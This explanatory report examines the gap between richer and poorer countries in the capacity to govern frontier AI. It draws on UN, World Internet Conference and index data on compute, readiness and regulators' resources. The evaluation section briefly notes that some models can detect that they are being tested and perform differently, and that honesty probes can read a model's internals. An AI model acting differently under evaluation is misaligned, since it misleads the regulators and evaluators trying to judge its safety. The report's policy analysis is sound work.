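# The governance gap for frontier AI between developing and developed countries, and the "intelligence divide"

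## What the intelligence divide is and what governing frontier AI requires

The intelligence divide is the unequal ability of countries to build, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). Diplomats and policy researchers use the term for inequalities in access to the specialised chips and data centres ("compute") that train and run AI models, in how well models handle different languages, in where engineers live, and in governments' ability to test a model or act when it does harm. The ability to govern matters most for frontier AI, which means the most capable models at a given time and the systems that people build on them. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). More than a billion people use conversational AI every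 week. Most governments therefore have to answer to their citizens for a technology that foreign companies design and control.

### Where the term comes from

An early use of the term "intelligence divide" in English dates from October 2025. Tong Xiaoling, an ambassador of the China Public Diplomacy Association, told a conference in Beijing that AI had led to "digital hegemony" and an emerging "intelligence divide" (Liu, *Experts call for joint AI governance as gap widens*, 2025). Tong wanted developing countries to have a stronger voice, so that AI would not become a club for wealthy nations.

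The worry predates the English phrase "intelligence divide". In September 2024, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, used the similar term "AI divide" in the official English title of his speech to a high-level meeting on AI capacity building, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024). The UN Secretary-General also described an emerging AI divide in a July 2025 report on funding capacity building, published in Chinese as *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案* (United Nations, 2025). The Secretary-General wrote that many countries lack the resources and access to design, build, deploy and use AI, and risk ending up as consumers of other countries' technology or suppliers of raw inputs to it.

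The difference between "intelligence divide" and "AI divide" may be partly a translator's choice. The common Chinese expression 智能鸿沟 joins 智能 ("intelligence"), the second half of the word for artificial intelligence (人工智能), to the word for a chasm. It translates literally as "intelligence divide" and idiomatically as "AI divide". Xiao Qian, an AI governance scholar at Tsinghua University, used the expression in an interview with the overseas edition of the People's Daily (人民日报海外版, *当鸿沟不断拉大，普惠如何实现？*, 2026) to describe what happens if competition becomes the only logic of AI development.

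Chinese research institutes took up the English phrase in 2026. In April, the World Internet Conference released *Evolution Trends, Multidimensional Impacts and Cooperative Governance Paths* (2026), a study of the "global intelligence divide" by Zhejiang Lab. In a July report from Fudan University in Shanghai, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao (2026) called the intelligence divide a new form of structural inequality that follows the digital divide.

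The best-known use of the term outside China is by Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, who told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2026 that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" (translation from Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The original French, "fracture de l'intelligence", is a play on "fracture numérique", the ordinary term for the digital divide, so Suminwa may have arrived at the phrase without any Chinese model. Suminwa also argued that AI governance cannot be reserved for a few powers or companies, and that developing countries should help to write the rules as well as get the technology (allAfrica's *Afrique*, 2026). A day later, Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, made nearly the same appeal and spoke of an "artificial intelligence divide".

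### How it differs from the digital divide and the AI divide

The digital divide is mainly a measurable gap in internet access. Yao cites International Telecommunication Union figures showing that 93% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2023, compared with 27% in low-income countries. Most AI still requires an internet connection, but having one is much less decisive than it once was. In its summary of the Zhejiang Lab study, the World Internet Conference said the newer question is whether a country has the infrastructure, expertise, governance capacity and innovation ecosystem to shape AI systems itself. A country without these may come to depend on foreign systems for medical diagnosis, teaching or public administration.

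"AI divide" is harder to distinguish from "intelligence divide" because writers use it in a narrow and a wide sense. The United Nations Panel starts with the narrow sense, a gap between those who have access to AI and those who do not. It then argues that access is not a sufficient measure, because a country can use foreign models and cloud services every day and still have no practical control over their standards or safeguards. In that wider sense, the AI divide and the intelligence divide are the same thing, and Yao switches between the two terms within a single chapter. Any difference is in emphasis, as speakers who choose "intelligence divide" tend to stress dependence and a voice in rule-making.

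Nobody has defined a measure of the intelligence divide, and doing so would be difficult because it is said to include so many different things. The Zhejiang Lab study lists the cost of computing power, the dominance of closed models and the clustering of talent as the divide's driving forces. Xiao lists compute, data, talent and governance capacity. Yao describes six divides, in computing, data, algorithms, tokens, applications and ecosystems. The least familiar is the token divide. Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and companies charge by the token. A common English word usually takes one token, while its equivalent in Amharic or Swahili may take several, sometimes more than a dozen, so a firm in Addis Ababa can pay several times as much as one in London to process the same content.

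An index could in principle combine token prices, data centres and doctoral graduates, but the choice of weights would be a matter of opinion. Governance is one of Xiao's four headings but is not among Yao's six. Two honest researchers could therefore measure "the intelligence divide" and disagree about whether it is narrowing or widening. Any figure given for the divide measures only one part of the concern that the term describes.

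### Frontier AI and where it is built

The definition of frontier AI determines which systems a government must be able to govern. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, includes general and specialised models at the limit of current capability, as well as the agents, groups of agents and robots that developers build on them. (An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using software tools, with little human intervention.) The report sets no threshold for model size or training computation. Such a threshold is easier for officials to apply, since developers can report the number before anyone tests the model, but it becomes outdated quickly. A definition based on capability keeps up with the technology, but it requires someone to measure capability, a skill that most governments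 are short of.

Figures on concentration use neighbouring categories. Stanford University's AI Index counts "notable" models, a looser class than frontier models, and a separate study locates the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, public and private. The United Nations Panel gives both for 2025:

| Location | Notable AI models | Share of computing power in the 500 largest known clusters |
|---|---|---|
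| United States | 59 | 75% |
| China | 35 | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 13 | 10% |

The United States and China account for 94 of the 107 notable models, or 88%, and for 90% of the computing power. Companies made 91% of these models, so decisions about training data, safeguards and release lie mostly with private firms. For 2024, the previous AI Index, as quoted by Yao, counted 40 American and 15 Chinese models. If both editions used the same counting method, China's output more than doubled in a year.

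The compute figures record where machines are located, but a company in Nairobi can rent time on a cluster in Virginia. They also omit any cluster that its owner has kept secret. For frontier AI, the cluster study is a better guide than the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, which Yao uses. The TOP500 lists 190 machines in North America, 153 in Europe and 141 in Asia, which makes Europe look almost level with North America, but these totals count machines of very unequal size and omit many of the largest AI clusters.

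### Country groups, and the problem of China

"Developing countries" here means the low- and middle-income countries in the World Bank's classification, and "developed economies" means the high-income ones. The classification sorts economies by national income per person. Many authors use other groupings. Yao and the UN Panel refer to the "global South", a political label without a fixed membership, and the UN often reports statistics separately for the "least developed countries", a much smaller official list. Figures for one group do not apply to another.

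China does not fit the split between developed and developing countries. The World Bank has for years classed it as an upper-middle-income country, and its diplomats call it a developing country, yet it builds frontier models and has the second-largest stock of AI compute. If China is counted as developing, developing countries hold at least 15% of the computing power in the largest clusters; otherwise, they share the remaining 10% with Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and all of Europe. An average for developing countries that includes China is a poor guide to Zambia or Bangladesh, so discussions of who builds AI need to treat China separately.

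The split between developed and developing countries is also inaccurate for many rich countries. The United Nations Panel judges that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. High income makes that expertise easier to buy but does not guarantee that a government has it.

### What a government has to be able to do

Governance capacity is a state's practical ability to make rules for AI, test systems, check compliance, respond to incidents and enforce the rules. To see what each task involves, suppose a health ministry in East Africa lets clinics use a foreign company's model to answer patients' questions in local languages.

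The ministry first needs rules that set out which systems are covered, what a clinic must do before it starts using one, and who is liable for bad advice. This is the easiest task to begin, because the ministry can borrow much of the text from another country's law. It is harder to know whether the borrowed text suits local conditions.

The next requirement is evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do, how it fails and how well its safeguards hold. Tests that a developer ran in English may be of little use to the ministry. The United Nations Panel cites examples from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, where machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in low-resource languages, those with little machine-readable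 text, than in English. Other problems affect any evaluator. A model may have picked up the answers to a public test during training, and so score well without being able to handle similar questions. Some models can detect that they are being tested, and may then perform differently. Agents need testing in realistic environments with the tools they will use, and these environments cost far more to build than a list of questions.

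The ministry also has to check a developer's claims, such as that its model refuses dangerous requests or passed a safety review. The Panel found that government experts currently see mainly the test data that developers choose to share, and that the companies under evaluation largely design the methods. Some checks require access to the model's internals. For example, one technique uses a second program that reads a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is honest, and an evaluator who can only send questions and read replies cannot apply it. Even a ministry with skilled staff has to persuade or compel the company to give it this access, or work with an institution that has already done so.

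Once the clinics are using the model, the government must be able to find out when something goes wrong. Nurses need to recognise a harmful answer as an AI incident and have somewhere to report it. Near misses are also worth recording. The company may not notice these problems itself, because it monitors for the uses and abuses it already knows about. The Panel gives the example of a mobile-money scam conducted in a local language in East Africa, which safeguards developed elsewhere may miss. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run or alter it, the original developer cannot see how people use it.

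Qiao and colleagues count human takeover, reduced functions, a return to an earlier version, and shutdown among the useful measures in an emergency. Who can take them depends on who controls the system. The ministry can tell clinics to stop using the model within the hour, if it knows which clinics have it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, only the developer can repair or withdraw it. If the model is open-weight, local engineers can change or switch off their own copy, and no foreign company can cut them off, but nobody can recall the copies that others have made.

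Enforcement is the last step and depends on all the earlier ones. A regulator needs evidence of a breach, legal authority over whoever committed it, and a penalty severe enough to deter. The ministry can suspend the clinics' licences, but the developer may have no office, staff or assets in the country. In that case, the ministry's strongest remaining threat is to block the service, which would also harm the patients who rely on it.

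### Whether a country can govern what it does not build

The United Nations Panel divides a country's AI capacity into three parts. Infrastructure capacity is the material base, above all compute within the country's borders. Talent capacity is the ability to train, attract and keep specialists and to raise general AI literacy. Governance and public service capacity is a state's understanding of AI and its power to steer, regulate and encourage its development. The Panel treats the three as linked, because a country without its own infrastructure or testing capacity is likely to lose specialists, and with them its influence on standards. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said in a United Nations press release (2026) that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist".

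Experts disagree about how tight these links are. Cui Shoujun of Renmin University told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that a country that has no large-model team of its own and has never carried out a large training run cannot judge what a technical standard means in negotiations. In the same interview, Xiao distinguished development capacity, which determines whether a country can develop AI, from governance capacity, which determines whether it can use AI safely and take part in making international rules.

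Cui's claim is too strong as a general rule. Many countries license medicines that they neither discover nor make, and testing a model takes different skills from training one. But the claim has some merit, because medicines regulators can demand trial data in an established form, and AI regulators have no equivalent yet. The people who know how to evaluate frontier models also tend to work where companies build them. A government can probably learn to govern AI without building it, but it will have to pay for experts and negotiate for access that the United States and China have at home.

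It is hard to tell from outside how much capacity a government has to govern frontier AI, but researchers can assess its governance readiness, the part of that capacity visible in public evidence of laws, institutions and procedures. By that standard, Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they examined were better prepared in their institutions than in evaluation and verification. Readiness can overstate capacity, because a new AI safety institute, a public body that evaluates advanced models, counts as evidence as soon as the government founds it, even if its staff have yet to test a model. It can also understate capacity, since a capable team inside a security agency may leave no public evidence.

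## How wide the gap in governance readiness is

Richer countries are better prepared to govern AI than poorer ones in two assessments published in 2026, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what researchers count. The assessment closest to frontier AI covers 24 countries and was published by Qiao and colleagues for the World Internet Conference in November 2026. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) covers 135 countries, but it is about AI and human rights, and a country can do well on it without being able to test a frontier model.

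### The 24-country assessment

Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eight are upper-middle-income: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye and Vietnam. Only three, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, are in the combined group of lower-middle- and low-income countries. Qiao and colleagues wanted countries at different stages of development, but they also needed enough public information on each, which favours governments that publish a lot.

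The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether the law requires anyone to report AI incidents, and used the answers to rate it on 22 indicators. Ratings run from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. Each rating depends on meeting a particular combination of conditions, not on a points total. For example, an A for incident reporting requires an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a specific incident. A country with the channel and the duty but no such record gets a B. The researchers describe arrangements rated S or A as "relatively stable".

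Laws and institutions count only if they existed on 31 August 2026, and actions such as enforcement or emergency exercises count only if they took place between January 2024 and that date. EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy. General data-protection and cybersecurity rules do not count unless they mention AI.

The indicators fall into six dimensions. The table gives the approximate share of the 24 countries with an S or an A, for indicators near the top and bottom of each dimension.

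| Dimension | Higher share | Lower share |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | Setting and updating standards: two-thirds | AI laws and policies: more than half |
| Technical safety and evaluation | Safety research: nearly half | Controls on deployment: one-fifth |
| Verification and compliance | Independent verification: over 40% | Incident reporting: one-quarter |
| Risk monitoring, warning and response | Monitoring of risk signals: two-thirds | Incident response and recovery: 40% |
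| Accountability and ecosystem governance | Permissions and tracing for AI agents: one-third | Division of legal responsibility: one-quarter |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | International participation: more than half | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises: under 30% |

Institutions are the most developed dimension of AI governance, and accountability is among the weakest. Many governments monitor AI risks, but far fewer have a working system for hospitals or companies to report AI incidents.

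High-income countries are ahead overall, with stronger rules, safety research, evaluation and specialised bodies. Upper-middle-income countries and the poorest group are at similar overall levels, well below the high-income group. Both are weak on accountability, but their other weaknesses differ. Upper-middle-income countries have made progress on institutions and on monitoring and response, but fall short on coordinated governance and capacity building. The poorest group's other main weakness is technical safety and evaluation.

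Institutions score higher than the other dimensions partly because of the scoring rules. A country can get an A for standards by adopting international standards unchanged, joining the international committee that writes them and publishing a work plan. An A for AI laws and policies requires only a bill before parliament and one official investigation of, or regulatory meeting about, a specific AI product. But for deployment controls, an authority must have actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. Comparing countries on the same indicator is therefore safer than comparing scores across indicators.

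Two of the indicators also put poorer countries at a disadvantage. To get an A for capacity building, a government must run or fund training for other countries, so one that only receives such help can get a B at most. An A for disclosure requires domestic organisations to publish transparency reports or safety commitments, which is unlikely in a country with no AI developers. A ministry could be quite good at regulating foreign models and still lose marks on both indicators, so the gap between rich and poor countries in this assessment partly reflects which countries give aid and which have an AI industry.

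### How much three countries can show

The poorest group has only three countries, so a dimension with four indicators yields 12 ratings, and changing one of them moves the group's result by 8.3 percentage points. Verification and monitoring have only three indicators each, so each of the group's nine ratings in those dimensions counts for 11 points. In the high-income group, a four-indicator dimension yields 52 ratings, which count for 1.9 points each. Overlooking a single decree in Ethiopia could therefore affect the published result more than four times as much as the same mistake in Canada.

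Errors of this kind matter less for the poorest group's overall share, because the group has 66 ratings and each one changes the share by at most 1.5 percentage points. The choice of countries matters much more, because each country accounts for a third of the ratings. Replacing India with a country that has no S or A ratings could lower the group's overall share by up to 33 percentage points.

India and Egypt are far from typical of the world's poorer countries. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University, places both in the most capable of four types of developing country. Two of the three countries in the sample's poorest group are therefore among the stronger states of the global South, which could be why the group appears level with upper-middle-income countries. A sample that included Chad, Nepal and Zambia might well have given a different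 result. Qiao and colleagues warn against extending their findings to countries outside the sample.

The upper-middle-income group has a similar problem with China, which builds frontier models and accounts for an eighth of the group's ratings. In a hypothetical example, if the group had stable arrangements in 40% of cases and China in 90%, the other seven countries would average 33%.

### Differences among developing countries

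Cai and Guan group countries by type instead of ranking them, because a ranking implies that all countries are following the same path and differ only in how far they have progressed. The types depend on what a country can do (its infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions) and what it wants from AI policy. "Development-first" countries, which include most members of the African Union, treat AI mainly as a tool for farming, health and education. "Rule-balancing" countries, mostly in South-East Asia, use non-binding regional guidelines to avoid committing to American, European or Chinese rules. "Sovereignty-shaping" countries try to write their own rules and build their own infrastructure. "External-embedding" countries, such as the Pacific island states, borrow most of their rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional organisations.

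The table gives the ranges for the countries that Cai and Guan list individually. The rank comes from the Government AI Readiness Index 2025, which covers 195 economies and is produced by the consultancy Oxford Insights.

| Type | Countries listed | Readiness rank | People online | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal | 68–96 | 32–72% | 3–28 |
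| Rule-balancing | Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam, Philippines | 34–46 | 67–98% | 42–198 |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, UAE, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Egypt, South Africa, Mexico | 15–77 | 65–100% | 13–296 |
| External-embedding | Costa Rica, Uruguay, Fiji, Cambodia | 55–118 | 68–92% | 10–12 (none given for Fiji) |

Cai and Guan conclude that the divide between the types is structural, with a pronounced gap in readiness between the two stronger types and the other two. Their own figures do not really support this, because the ranks seem to decline gradually rather than drop sharply. Mexico, in the strongest type, ranks 77th, behind Kenya (68th), Nigeria (70th) and Rwanda (74th). Uruguay, in the type that supposedly depends on outside templates, ranks 55th, ahead of South Africa.

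The types are more useful as a description of policy. Rwanda adopted Africa's first dedicated AI policy in 2023, with three data centres and about a third of its people online. Uruguay has a clear strategy but little domestic capacity for technical regulation. A single average for "the global South" would hide the differences between these countries, which need different kinds of help. Cai and Guan acknowledge that they examined about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies, that their data come from different years, and that placing a country in a type involves judgement.

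### Gaps in rich countries

Advanced economies are ahead of developing countries in governance readiness, but many are still poorly prepared. The United Nations Panel wrote in July 2026 that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change and adapt their rules to it. The Panel's own summary makes a more limited claim, referring to "many" advanced economies and to the narrower skill of assessing frontier models. The Panel gives no staff numbers. It cites a 2024 article by Roberts and colleagues on the barriers to global AI governance, which may be out of date because the field changes quickly.

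Newer evidence from the 24-country assessment supports the same conclusion. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of the countries, or at most nine, have stable arrangements for adversarial testing and system-level evaluation. Even if all nine are high-income, four of the 13 high-income countries lack them. About a quarter of the sample, or six countries, have stable arrangements for incident reporting, so more than half of the high-income countries must lack them, even in the unlikely case that no developing country has them. Under the same assumption, about eight of the 13 lack stable arrangements for deployment controls.

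These 13 governments are among the richer and more active in AI policy. Many of them have the same kinds of gaps as developing countries, though smaller, in the tasks that matter most once a frontier model is in use.

### The 135-country index

The Global Index on Responsible AI gives a much wider view of written rules, covering 135 countries. Its publisher, the South African think tank Global Center on AI Governance, hired a local expert in each country. The experts collected more than 68,000 data points covering November 2023 to September 2025, so the newest evidence is almost a year older than that in the 24-country assessment. Each country's score, out of 100, combines government policy, the work of civil society groups and background conditions. The topics range from children's rights and labour protection to AI safety.

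The Center announced the results under the title *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Countries in the global North average 55 points and those in the global South 27. The world average is about 35. Africa has the lowest regional average, 22, and only six of the 39 African countries in the index score above the world average: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco. Rwanda is not among them, despite its early start.

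The Center describes the divide as widening, but its figures can also support the claim that the South is catching up. Since the first edition, the average number of topics on which a country has some framework has risen from 2.5 to 4.7 in the South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the North. The gap has grown from 5.7 topics to 6.4, but Northern countries now cover 2.4 times as many topics as Southern countries, down from 3.3 times.

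The contrast is sharper for binding rules. In the South, 78% of these frameworks are non-binding, against 42% in the North. Given the averages above, a typical Southern country has binding rules on about one topic and a typical Northern country on more than six. This difference is probably the index's best single measure of the gap in written law.

The Moroccan news site Le360 reported in *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) that 79.5% of AI governance indicators in Africa are "not covered by a legal ...". Each indicator covers one topic in one country, so this is not the share of African countries without an AI law. Most of the remaining 20.5% also seem to lack fully binding laws, because Le360 reports that fully binding frameworks cover only 4.68% of the indicators.

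The Center's own counts suggest that 79.5% is the share of country-topic combinations with no framework of any kind, not even a voluntary guideline. The Center found 170 cases of an African country having a framework on a topic, and 21% of these frameworks are legally enforceable. If the 170 cases are the remaining 20.5%, there are about 830 combinations in total, or roughly 21 topics for each of the 39 countries. Enforceable rules would then cover a little over 4% of the combinations, close to the 4.68% that Le360 gives. The share without binding law would therefore be higher than 79.5%.

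Africa is less exceptional than this figure suggests. If the index has about 21 topics, the average Southern country has no framework for 78% of them, almost the same as the African figure, compared with about 47% for the average Northern country. Some of these topics, such as the environmental effects of AI, have little to do with whether a government could deal with a dangerous model.

There is evidence of implementation for 55% of active frameworks worldwide and 45% of those in the South. In Africa, the rate is about 66% for labour and skills, where a training programme would count as implementation, but only 20% for ethics and sustainability. Public disclosure of the government's own algorithms, which only 18% of the 135 countries require, is the weakest indicator.

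### The 118 countries said to be left out

Another common measure of the gap is participation in AI governance. The United Nations Panel wrote in July 2026 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The Panel credited a 2025 report by the UN Conference on Trade and Development, but the number comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), in which a UN advisory body counted the parties to seven prominent non-UN AI initiatives. Seven countries were party to all of the initiatives, and 118 were party to none.

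The wording of the original count has changed as others have repeated it. A country that is not party to any of the seven agreements may still take part in discussions elsewhere. Some of the seven were statements by clubs such as the G7, which other governments could not have joined. The sample also deliberately excluded the UN's own work, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The original count was good evidence that a few countries dominated the forums outside the UN in 2024, but it did not measure participation in AI governance everywhere.

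Days after the Panel repeated the figure, the Global Dialogue, the UN's new annual meeting on AI governance, opened in Geneva. The CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the meeting as the first international AI forum where all 193 UN member states sat at the same table. Both accounts can be correct if all 193 members were entitled to take part and about 30 did not attend.

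The 118 figure is out of date. If it refers to the UN's 193 members, the other 75 countries were party to at least one of the seven initiatives. Even if all 75 sent delegations to Geneva, the remaining 88 delegations must have come from the 118 countries counted as not engaged, or about three-quarters of them.

Attendance is a weak form of influence. Cai and Guan observe that developing countries have the most say in forums like the General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, and the least in technical standards bodies and export-control arrangements. A delegation that spends two days in Geneva may return to a ministry where no one can run an evaluation. The 118 figure should no longer be used to describe attendance, but neither number is evidence of who shapes the rules, which is the more important question.

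### What written evidence shows about practice

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which covers 135 countries, states in its methodology that it does not directly assess whether measures achieve their aims or how AI systems affect people's rights in practice. It also warns that differences in the available evidence may affect the results. In the 24-country assessment, a "no" means only that the researchers found nothing in the sources they searched.

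Public evidence can overstate or understate what a government can do, and the error is unlikely to be the same everywhere. Countries with good websites and searchable legal databases, which are mostly richer, will tend to look better prepared relative to other countries than they really are. Hiring a local expert in every country, as the Global Center on AI Governance did, reduces the problem but doesn't help where no records were made.

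Indices also disagree about individual countries because they measure different things. Nigeria scores 45.93 on the Global Index on Responsible AI, slightly above Singapore's 45.21 and China's 43.58, but Oxford Insights, as quoted by Cai and Guan, ranks Singapore seventh in the world and Nigeria 70th. The United States scores 53.34 on the responsible AI index, behind Uruguay and Colombia. That ordering is plausible as a measure of how many commitments a government has made on AI and human rights, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that Uruguay is better placed than the United States to find out whether a new model can help someone build a weapon.

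Two findings are fairly safe despite all this, because two projects with different publishers, samples and methods both support them. High-income countries are ahead, and rules are more common than evidence that anyone uses them. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, as is the order of countries within the developing world, including the apparent tie between the upper-middle-income and poorest groups.

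Records of action are better evidence than texts, and some of the 130 questions in the 24-country assessment cover them. Qiao and colleagues checked whether an authority had suspended an AI system, whether a domestic institution had published adversarial tests of a particular model, and whether officials had rehearsed an AI emergency. But a single case since 2024 is enough for a "yes", even if it went badly. For the health ministry whose clinics use a foreign model, a more telling test would be a drill to measure how many hours officials need to list every clinic that uses the model, reach the developer and have the model switched off. Neither index includes such a measurement.

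## Why many governments lack the capacity to regulate AI

Most governments that struggle to regulate AI have too few specialists and too little money, and the companies that hold the information they need are usually abroad. Many also lack older institutions that an AI regulator would rely on, such as a data protection authority or a digital forensics unit. Some of these problems are specific to AI, while others would hold back any new regulator in a poor country. It is also possible that some governments could do more but have chosen to put investment and access to technology first.

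### Staff and money

Staff and money can run short even in a regulator that works fairly well, such as Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner. The *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* includes the office's own account of its year to June 2025. The office spent nearly all of its budget of 860.3 million shillings (about $6.7 million), opened three regional offices, hired 12 people and received 2,071 complaints. It listed keeping its staff among its main risks, because companies want the same data protection experts. Civil service pay usually follows fixed grades, so training an official may raise the salary a bank would offer without raising the official's government pay. The account has no salary figures, so it doesn't show how large the pay gap is. People who can evaluate frontier models are even harder to find than data protection experts.

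The Kenyan Treasury also released money late, which delayed the office's work. A public awareness programme planned for all 47 counties reached only 22 because of budget limits. Kenya News Agency (2025) reported that the office's plan for 2025–2029 would cost 12.64 billion shillings, or nearly three times the 2024–25 budget per year on average. The commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, said that the "resource envelope is becoming narrower" and that the office would look to industry, among others, to help cover the deficit. This could create a conflict of interest if the office later has to investigate a company that helped fund it.

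Evaluating models is also harder for small countries to afford, because much of the cost is fixed. Testing whether a model gives safe medical advice takes roughly the same skills and equipment in Rwanda as in Germany, but Rwanda has a far smaller budget.

Companies outspend even rich governments. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London think tank Chatham House, compares the £100 million that the UK committed to its AI Safety Institute over two years with an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. The contrast exaggerates the problem, because a regulator can test a model without building a data centre. More usefully, the paper notes that most regulators lack the computing power to run their own tests of frontier models, so they rely on companies' reports or on access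 that companies grant voluntarily.

### Information that developers hold

A developer knows what data it trained a model on, which tests the model failed, how its safeguards work and what customers use it for, but a regulator generally knows only what the developer has decided to publish or share. This information asymmetry makes it hard even to ask for the right documents, since an official cannot request the results of a test that nobody outside the company has heard of. The United Nations Panel concluded that, without the kind of standardised independent assessment that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance that a model is safe depends largely on the developer's goodwill. According to Chatham House, regulators also cannot compel wholesale disclosure of training data or safety results, which companies treat as trade secrets.

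*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, July 2026) argues that the "black box" is largely a myth and that an auditor mostly needs to know what happened to the people affected by a system, not how the model works inside. The study draws on ten years of audits by Eticas, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

A Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children for risk. The model reportedly achieved 0.94 on a standard measure of ranking, which means that, given one child whom the authorities had separated from their family and one whom they had not, it would rate the first as higher risk 94% of the time. But the government sent alerts only for children above a certain score, and at that threshold the model missed 27% of the children who were separated. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left that age group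 out of both training and testing. Auditors could find these faults without access to the model's internals, but they needed the government's data, which they got because the system's funder had asked for the audit.

This approach suits harms that show up in records, but it is much less useful for finding out, before release, whether a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid. The example also suggests that foreign developers are not the only ones withholding information. The institutions that commissioned the audit received it in March 2020 and have never released it. In India, Amnesty International could not finish auditing a welfare system run by the state of Telangana because it was denied access.

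### Small markets and distant companies

A regulator's leverage over a foreign company depends partly on how much the company would lose by leaving. If a developer earns $1 million a year in a country and a new testing rule would cost it $2 million, it will probably ignore the rule or withdraw. If it earned $200 million there, it would almost certainly comply. Foreign developers may therefore ignore a small country's regulator even when the law is well drafted and the officials are competent.

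Long supply chains make this worse. One company may train the model, a second may host it and a third may build the application. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that each can truthfully say that the obligation belongs to someone else. They note that the European Union has struggled with the same problem, so having a large market helps but does not solve it.

There is some evidence of this from Kenya, where the data protection office lists the "reluctance of data superpowers (e.g., Facebook)" to follow data protection rules among the issues it faces. The office doesn't describe a particular case, so the remark is better evidence of what it expects than of how often companies refuse.

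### Missing foundations

An AI regulator can usually build on existing institutions. A data protection authority can require a company to explain how it uses personal data, and the complaints it receives may contain the first signs of an AI problem. Police forensic units preserve evidence, and courts can order a reluctant agency to open its systems. In Buenos Aires, court-ordered technical examinations found that a facial recognition system meant only for finding fugitives had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. Two civil society groups brought the constitutional challenge, which did not require a specialised AI regulator.

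Many countries lack these foundations. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026*, which draws on survey answers from 36 African countries, describes police units with too few staff, outdated tools and a shortage of certified cybercrime investigators. In INTERPOL's survey a year earlier, only 30% of countries had a system for reporting cyber incidents and 29% had a repository for digital evidence.

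Kenya is better placed to regulate AI. Its data protection office has received 9,061 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders since the country passed its data protection law in 2019, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Even so, the office warns that AI "may lack legal framework".

A law and an agency may also fail to reach the people they are meant to protect. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) uses a household in Amman as an illustration. Jordan has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy, but a domestic worker filmed by a smart camera may not know where the footage goes or which authority could help her. An AI regulator that waits for complaints would not hear from her either.

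### Tests built for English and for rich countries

A regulator with staff, money and access still needs suitable tests. Test sets exist mostly in English and a few other widely used languages. At the launch of a research network on AI safety in the global South, Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission said that most models are evaluated only in English (Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*). The United Nations Panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have the social, digital and data foundations needed for meaningful inclusion in AI. For these languages, a lack of investment is a bigger obstacle than a lack of these foundations.

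Translating an English test would solve only part of the problem, because people use AI for different things in different places. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas assessed 13 systems in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia-Pacific with the German development agency GIZ. The systems included a tool that identifies disease in Ghanaian cashew trees, a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a chatbot that gives farming advice in Kenya and India. A regulator testing the farming chatbot would need to know which crops people grow, what they call the pests and whether the recommended pesticide is on sale. No standard benchmark covers this. The chatbot's developers had checked its answers carefully but had no structured defence against prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input that can make it behave in unintended ways) and no plan for AI incidents.

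### How much safety institutes can help

AI safety institutes were meant to give governments some of the expertise they lacked. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count 11 members in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, of which only Kenya and Singapore are in the global South. They say the average institute has a budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff, and that the institutes' mandates do not cover systems already in use.

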